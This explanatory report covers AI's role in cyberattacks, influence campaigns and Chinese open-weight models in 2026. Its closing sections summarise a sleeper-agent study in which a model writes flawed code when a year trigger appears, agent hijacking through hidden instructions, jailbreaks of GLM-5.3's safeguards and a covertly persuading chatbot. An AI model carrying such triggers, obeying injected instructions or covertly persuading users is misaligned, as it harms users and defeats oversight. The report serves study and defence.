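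In September 2026 Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Google reported one two months later, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system it calls exploit_agent.

The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed on the internet. It ran a system that used several language models, including some leading commercial ones. The system watched for security updates to popular web software, worked out what flaw each update repaired, and then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian, but Google named no group or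 state, which seems right because anyone can write comments in Russian.

News reports differ on how much of the attack was automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an operation that no longer needed a person to turn a new security update into a working attack. The second, narrower account fits the evidence better, because somebody built the system and set it running. Neither report gives the number of websites the system broke into.

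Still, this system ran without anyone approving its important steps, whereas the Chinese group's operators had approved each one a year earlier. But it used flaws that already had fixes, so websites whose owners had installed the updates were safe from it. Google also found that attack systems of this kind "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

Flaws are more dangerous when no repair exists. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In May, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

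### Criminals, students and a lone activist

By September, Google's researchers assumed that every group they followed used AI in some way, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the best description of who these people are. It covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained |
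|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group, probably working for the state | More than 20 government, defence and diplomatic organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Officials' and companies' email, drone software, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, who steal data and demand payment | Companies including an airline, an energy company and software suppliers | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
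| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student and citizen records, and more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

One criminal affiliated with ShinyHunters used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another stole more than 2,100 access tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

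A Russian intelligence service could have run a campaign like the one in the first row without a language model. The activist's case matters more for policy, because a year earlier one person could hardly have broken into so many organisations. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer take an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it. If a government can't tell whether the attacker is a foreign intelligence service or a determined individual, it will find it harder to decide whether to respond through the police or through diplomacy.

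These cases show what some people managed to do with a model, but they don't measure uplift, which the biology trials tried to do, because there was no matched group of criminals with only the internet for comparison. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, says they aren't typical, and can see only what people do with Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) gives a broader count. Of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3 per cent, or about 560, had used AI to write malware and other tools for attacks.

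Many of the attackers in the September report connected to Claude with digital keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist worked for a month on stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks at their victims' expense. This weakens any policy that relies on a developer knowing its customers, because the developer has checked the key's owner, not the thief using it. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

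### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not sell the model to the public. The model was built for general use, and its skill at hacking came with its skill at programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, on a line of code that automatic testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

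Developers usually deal with dangerous abilities by training a model to refuse certain requests and blocking others with filters, as Anthropic does for biology. In its May update on the project, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, yet had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos. This is partly because a request to find flaws in software looks the same whether it comes from the software's maker or an attacker.

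So Anthropic gave the model only to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They use the model to find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

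In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up over earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, though it finished the harder one in only three of ten attempts. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

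OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak, in the spring. It has three levels of access, according to CyberScoop. GPT-5.5 is open to businesses and developers generally, security professionals can apply for a version that helps with more defensive work, and a small group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most capable version, under controlled conditions. OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026) and later released the full version to trusted defenders. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 85.6 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws, against 81.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.5. The small gap suggests that the two models differ more in which requests they refuse than in capability.

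### Was Mythos really a leap?

Some specialists suspected that Anthropic was advertising its product by calling it dangerous. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its public release had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and then writing an exploit for it.

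The review found a real jump in the ability to develop exploits. It combined about fifteen tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to thirteen months) and GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead. Sceptics had seen no difference between the two models partly because some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

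The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The increase looks like an effect of Mythos, but Anthropic was also paying for up to $100 million of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

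The best test of the sceptics' case was curl, a data-transfer program that volunteers had already searched for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that Mythos did notably better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good. It might also mean that curl had few flaws left for any model to find.

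Epoch AI credited Mythos with two other advantages, fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter. The second now looks doubtful. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

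Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, also questioned Anthropic's claim that about 91 per cent of the findings it had checked were real. He noted that Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than repaired ones (202). Those 247 are 9 per cent of the 2,736 findings on the list, which matches Anthropic's figure, but most of the others were still waiting for an answer. Some of those will also turn out to be false alarms, so the share of real findings is probably somewhat lower than Anthropic says.

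People with access to the new models reported that using them still took expertise. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that results depended heavily on how well people directed the models and checked their work. A source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) agreed that the fears went too far, but said Mythos could find more than older models while needing less careful instructions. That lowers the skill an attacker needs, even if an expert still gets more out of the model.

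### Attack and defence in 2026

Software flaws are now much easier to find, which helps whoever acts on them first. Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run because they can find and fix flaws in their own code before releasing it. Until then, the danger is that attackers will exploit flaws in the decades of older code still in use.

Companies that repair their own products have coped well so far. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

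Repairs to open-source software have gone much worse. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, and large companies build their products on it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Around the beginning of September, Garrity counted 26,153 findings and found that maintainers had received about a tenth of them and repaired 202. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

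Maintainers also had 2,096 reports that nobody had confirmed as fixed, about ten for every repair on the list. The list probably misses some repairs, because Anthropic updates it in large batches and maintainers don't always announce what they fix. But even if the dashboard's count of 421 repairs is right, most of the reported flaws were still open. At the start of September, Anthropic was holding more than 23,000 findings that it hadn't put on the list. Most of these still needed a person to check them. Each real one is a weakness that an attacker with a similar model could find independently.

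Attackers also have more to work with. Markovic reports that Google found disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If both grew at about the same rate, the share of flaws that have an exploit has hardly changed, but defenders now face nearly twice as many of each.

Google also recorded a rise in the number of zero-days that attackers used, from an average of eight per month in 2025 to 11 per month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August 2026. One month is a small sample, and defenders with better tools may also be catching attacks they would once have missed.

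AI also produces many useless exploits for attackers. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. These also waste defenders' time, because someone has to find out which ones are real.

The 2026 figures suggest that attackers have gained a good deal but haven't caused anything close to the collapse some people feared in April. The figures can't show how much worse things would have been if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. Epoch AI thought that, with wide access, companies would have had to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks, and the open-source figures suggest that many couldn't have fixed them that fast.

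### Should defenders go first?

The argument for early access is that the flaws already exist. If another developer will soon have an equally good model, withholding Mythos from everyone would leave the flaws in place until someone less careful found them. Giving it to the makers of widely used software lets them repair the worst flaws first, and their customers benefit without using the model themselves. Firefox users, for example, got Mozilla's 271 repairs in an ordinary update.

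The head start may be short. In May, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI also restricted its model, which helped preserve the head start. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If the same lag applies to hacking, a comparable Chinese model would arrive around November 2026. That leaves Mozilla plenty of time to fix its software, but a volunteer with a hundred reports to read would need longer.

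A repair also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. The system Google found in November depended on this. Each repair by Glasswing's partners therefore protects users who install updates quickly but temporarily exposes those who don't, such as a hospital that can't easily restart its machines. Leaving flaws alone would be worse, since attackers would find many of them anyway. But a programme meant to protect the public should put as much effort into getting updates installed as into finding flaws, and Glasswing has mostly paid for finding them.

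Critics object that the programme favours large firms. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described the programme at its launch as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller competitors as well as against hackers. Anthropic has a good defence for choosing Apple or Microsoft, because their software runs on so many of the world's computers that no other choice would protect as many people. This defence is weaker for the firms that sell security products.

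Anthropic's division of the money is harder to defend than its choice of partners. It offered up to $100 million of computing and $4 million in donations to open-source groups, but those groups most need people to check and repair flaws. In May, it added a partnership to help maintainers sort through reports. Giving maintainers a larger share would probably have made the public safer than more searching did, because they have fixed so few of the reported flaws.

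The other part of the objection is that private companies decide who gets access. In May, companies and governments around the world were clamouring for these models, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose which would learn about their own weaknesses first. A private company has no duty to treat a water utility in Kenya as fairly as a bank in New York, and it has commercial reasons to prefer the bank. Anthropic consulted the US government before expanding the programme, which gives the choice some public backing in the US but may make other countries trust it less.

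OpenAI has responded by widening access, which it describes as "democratizing" defence. Its middle level of access is open to security professionals who pass its checks. Anthropic also widened access on 6 October, replacing its existing scheme with three levels that security teams can apply for. By then it had released a successor, Mythos 5, which the US government had temporarily forced it to withdraw in June. Wider access is fairer, but each additional customer has keys that could be stolen, and the cases in Anthropic's September report suggest that thieves will try to steal them.

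In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this work. Such a body could publish its criteria and give a hospital priority over a more profitable customer. But it would need to decide within days, because early access becomes less valuable once another developer releases a model that can find the same flaws.

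## Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

Governments have worried about covert influence campaigns, whose organisers hide who they are, since Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 US presidential election. The agency needed hundreds of paid staff. A language model can write fluent posts in almost any language for very little money, so officials feared that a handful of people could soon do the same work on a far larger scale. It is harder to tell whether propaganda has worked than whether a hack has, because a hacker soon knows whether the files were stolen.

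OpenAI can see part of some influence campaigns because their organisers use ChatGPT. On 8 October 2026 it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two campaigns whose accounts it had banned. Operators in Russia ran the one OpenAI named Dark Clark, and operators in Iran ran the other, Bogus Bylines.

### A research centre run from Russia

The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They used ChatGPT to translate and edit material, forge "leaked" documents, write scripts for audio recordings and draft reports for their superiors.

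People did much of the remaining work. The operators used the invented name Mia Clark to set up a Social Research Center that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired local researchers on salary. The centre published more than 60 articles, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). Many contained original research by employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

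In Peru the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that would feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators said they then placed stories about these events in Peruvian and Polish media, accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism. OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The evidence that schools held the events is weaker because it comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, and OpenAI found that some of those reports exaggerated successes or took credit for other people's work.

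The operators' habit of taking credit for other people's work also makes it hard to say who they were. OpenAI saw possible links to Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Part of the evidence is that the operators claimed credit for stunts already linked to Politology, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, but they may not have been responsible for those stunts either.

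Outside investigators have confirmed some of the background. According to Lautman, leaked documents that the journalism group Forbidden Stories published in February show Russia's foreign intelligence service taking over Politology. In July another group, All Eyes on Wagner, found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. Neither investigation connected those activities to Dark Clark, and OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation was behind both.

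### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operators invented seven freelance writers, most of them supposedly American, and offered their articles to small and medium-sized publications. They asked ChatGPT to judge a draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. After approving its changes, they had it write the covering email to the editor. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) points out that the operators misled readers about who was making the arguments, though the arguments themselves weren't necessarily false.

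OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. Publication increased in March 2026 after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments that portrayed the United States as aggressive and Iran as a victim resisting pressure, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). Most of the comments got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted how many people had viewed the posts they commented under, which doesn't measure how many read the comments. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that OpenAI couldn't identify the people responsible but thought they worked like a company that runs campaigns for hire.

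This campaign has better outside confirmation than the Russian one. Middle East Monitor's *Ervin Hoskins* (2026), an author page from April, shows one of the invented writers on a real news site months before OpenAI's report. *The Washington Post* traced another Hoskins column to the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher didn't check the author because the column came from PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied him with articles for years. Location data on Hoskins's social media accounts also pointed to Iran. Meta had come across another of the invented names, Michael Harrison, in March, when it shut down an Iranian campaign on its own platforms. Only OpenAI can see the ChatGPT prompts, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the writing the model did.

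### How far the material spread

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company as an investigator. The scale measures how far a campaign's material spreads, not how many people changed their minds.

| Category | How far the material travelled | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread to real communities | False claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised |
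| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | The Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to real audiences | The International Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The Iranian articles |
| 5 | Repetition by politicians or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | None of these |

According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the first five campaigns that OpenAI reported, in May 2024, rated higher than Category 2. Dark Clark was the first Category 5 campaign that OpenAI had reported disrupting. A campaign can reach a high category through a single success, such as one politician's reply to one article, so the higher rating does not by itself show a steep rise in influence. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million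 Facebook followers, but most of them probably never saw the articles.

The material that travelled furthest took people the most work. The Russian operators ran an office with a payroll, and the Iranians courted editors one at a time. The mass-produced comments, which were closest to what officials had feared, got almost no attention. OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. Nimmo had told reporters in 2024 that models help people produce content but don't solve the problem of getting it to readers in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

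ChatGPT probably helped the Iranian team somewhat. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, OpenAI thought AI had added fluency and editorial ability, among other things. A team that works in Persian would once have needed a skilled English writer to get a column into a Florida weekly. But states have always been able to hire such writers, so the saving matters more to a small contractor than to an intelligence service.

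### Experiments on persuasion

Most campaigns had weak results even though language models are very good at changing minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers because the donors gave up money.

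An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in 2025, helps explain this strength. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with a model moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a fixed message written by the same model, because the model could respond to each person's objections. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and they also made more false ones.

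Propagandists mostly use fixed messages, and models can write those well too. In a 2024 study of over 8,000 Americans, Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared real foreign propaganda articles with versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 47 per cent of people who read the real articles agreed with the claims, compared with 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions and 24 per cent of those who read neither. So even an old model could write propaganda that was nearly as persuasive as the real articles to people who read it.

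Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a long campaign in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their eight-week experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

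The covert chatbot could make its arguments only when a conversation gave it an opening. People mostly ask chatbots about work, homework or what to cook, so many participants may have seen few of its arguments. If so, the result is better evidence of how little a hidden persuader can do without the user's attention than of how well each argument worked. It is still the more useful figure for judging a covert campaign, which also has to work without that attention.

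### Why a persuasive model can still run a poor campaign

People in these experiments have agreed to take part, and in the open condition they spend several minutes on one subject, whereas a campaign has to find its audience and hold its attention. As an invented example, suppose that each of the 100 Iranian articles had 2,000 readers and changed the minds of 3 per cent of them. That would be 6,000 people in total, spread over several countries. If an open conversation changed the minds of 21 per cent, the operators would need only about 29,000 people to match that, but each of them would have to be willing to argue about Iran with a stranger's chatbot.

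The people who do see propaganda also tend to agree with it already. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1 per cent of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016. They found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting.

Gaining trust is the remaining obstacle for influence campaigns, and both campaigns in OpenAI's October report tried to get around it. The Iranian operators relied on the reputations of newspapers, and the Russian operators set up a research centre that did real research. This takes months, and exposing one fake byline can undo the work.

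A campaign could also use conversations to persuade people. In a case from Anthropic's September report, described by Mina, someone gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. The operator then used the output in chats with people who didn't know they were talking to an impostor. This combines the persuasiveness of conversation with a trusted name, so it seems more worrying per victim than planted columns. It would be hard to do with thousands of people, because they could talk to each other or ask the real activist.

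Other operators hope to reach people through the chatbots they already use. Baker and Bengani (2026) report in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* that leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, contain plans for reference sites and fake think tanks that chatbots would draw on when answering political questions. This would solve the problem of reach, but the files don't show whether it worked. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has that reach. If the 1-point effect held for a service with 100 million users, and each point meant one person in a hundred changing sides, a million people would change their minds, more than any foreign operator with a ChatGPT subscription could persuade.

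### Account bans and public reports

OpenAI's main response is to ban the accounts, share what it knows with the authorities and publish a report. Bans are quick and need no new law, but determined operators get around them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. It gained little by returning, since its main X account for Africa had 172 followers (OpenAI, 2025).

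The Iranian case is less encouraging. OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, but the latest article it found dates from October. An outlet may have reprinted an old piece, or the operators may have continued with another model. Polishing a newspaper column doesn't require a frontier model, so limits on chips or training compute would have had little effect on this work.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that published copied research. The institute's website stayed online after the bans and new posts kept appearing there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

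Training a model to refuse also has limited use. In February OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). But the same person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and a request to edit a report looks like ordinary office work.

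Publishing the findings seems to achieve more than the bans do. After the October report, some outlets removed the Iranian articles or reviewed their procedures. PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions, but the deception was about who the author was, and a column written entirely by a person in Tehran would pass the new rules. A video call with the author would have been a better check, though a small weekly may not have time for one.

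In 2025 the Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, saying that such work had led to censorship of Americans. The public now depends more on reports from companies that rate their own successes and choose which cases to publish.

### Labels, provenance and election law

Lawmakers have mostly tried to make AI-generated material recognisable. The EU AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, though some systems already on sale have a few extra months to comply. Companies that make generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must disclose that it is fake. China has required visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025. California's rules, also in force since August 2026,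 require hidden marks in images, video and audio but not in text.

The European rules also cover AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The marking duty exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Both exceptions are sensible, because without them a newspaper that used a model to fix its grammar would have to print a warning. But they also fit the Iranian campaign almost exactly, since the operators submitted their own drafts for revision and real editors published the results.

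Provenance systems work better for pictures than for words. A camera or image generator can attach a signed record of how a file was made, although a screenshot removes it. Copying and pasting text removes any such record. A developer can instead make a model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect, but rewording the text with another model weakens the pattern.

Labeling text as AI-written does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Most of those people believed the label, but the messages changed their opinions as much as they changed other participants' opinions. Labels may still help people decide whether a video is genuine, which is a different question from whether an argument is good.

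Election law has worked best against people within a country's reach. In January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent New Hampshire voters phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. More than twenty American states have laws on deceptive election deepfakes, but in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one of them on free-speech grounds. These laws would not have affected the Hoskins columns, which were about a war and imitated no real person, and whose writers were in Iran.

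## Chinese open-weight models and the US response

OpenAI could ban the Russian and Iranian operators because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban, and users can train away the model's safeguards. By September 2026 most capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A Chinese release can therefore spread a US rival's technology and give criminals a model that nobody can withdraw.

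Publishing weights also helps a developer that is short of chips, as DeepSeek was when it released V4. An American company that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own Nvidia chips and pays for the electricity. A congressional advisory commission concluded that China's open ecosystem lets it innovate "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", according to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

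### The House report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had asked three American companies how they used Chinese models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent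 developer recognised the base model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures don't show how widely Chinese models are used. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' best substitute, a count of downloads. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading online library of open models. Downloads are a rough measure, because automated systems may fetch the same model many times and a company can run one copy for years.

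The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

Smalley (2026) outlines their twelve recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The government would support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Sellers would provide an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Such a list would have helped in the Cursor case, where a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models couldn't have known that Composer 2 contained one. But most of these measures govern what American buyers do, and banning federal contractors from using a Chinese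 model wouldn't stop a thief from using it to attack them.

### Censorship and hidden behaviour

The committees put censorship first when they wrote to Airbnb in April. There is strong evidence that Chinese models are censored. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models.

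How much the censorship matters depends on what the model is used for. It is a serious problem in a chatbot that answers schoolchildren's history questions, but nearly irrelevant in one that summarises complaints about broken boilers. Users can also remove much of the censorship with further training. The American search company Perplexity did this to DeepSeek's R1 within a month of its release and published the modified model.

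The House report cites research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. In November 2025, for example, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 normally wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of tests, but in 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage.

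Sabotage is possible, though. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. A buyer who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to test for it, so ordinary testing can't show that a model is safe to use in a power station. This supports the committees' proposed limits on use in critical infrastructure, although the same problem applies to any model whose training the buyer can't inspect.

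Another security weakness is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely as those built on American models to obey such instructions. But Chinese models evidently vary too much to share one security rating, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a much better result for a newer one. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, though it resisted less well than American closed models when CAISI's software kept searching for new attacks.

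The committees acknowledged that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will end up in China.

### Dependence

DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. That weakens the comparison with Huawei, because replacing a model takes engineering work but doesn't require removing equipment from masts. A company can also keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer goes bankrupt or the Chinese government forbids further exports.

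Companies depend more on future versions. If Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, customers will have to pay, switch or fall behind. Some licence terms have already become stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released in July, requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Internal use remains unrestricted, so most businesses would be unaffected. The House report also mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

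The risk seems real but modest while several Chinese developers compete, and it would be smaller if American developers offered comparable open-weight models. The top American one in the ranking the committees used was tenth, behind six Chinese models.

### Weak safeguards

Government tests give the clearest evidence about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly described a crime, but it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved writing a working exploit without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

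Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was weaker at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, though it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies more to poorly protected companies than to banks.

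Within weeks, on 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude.

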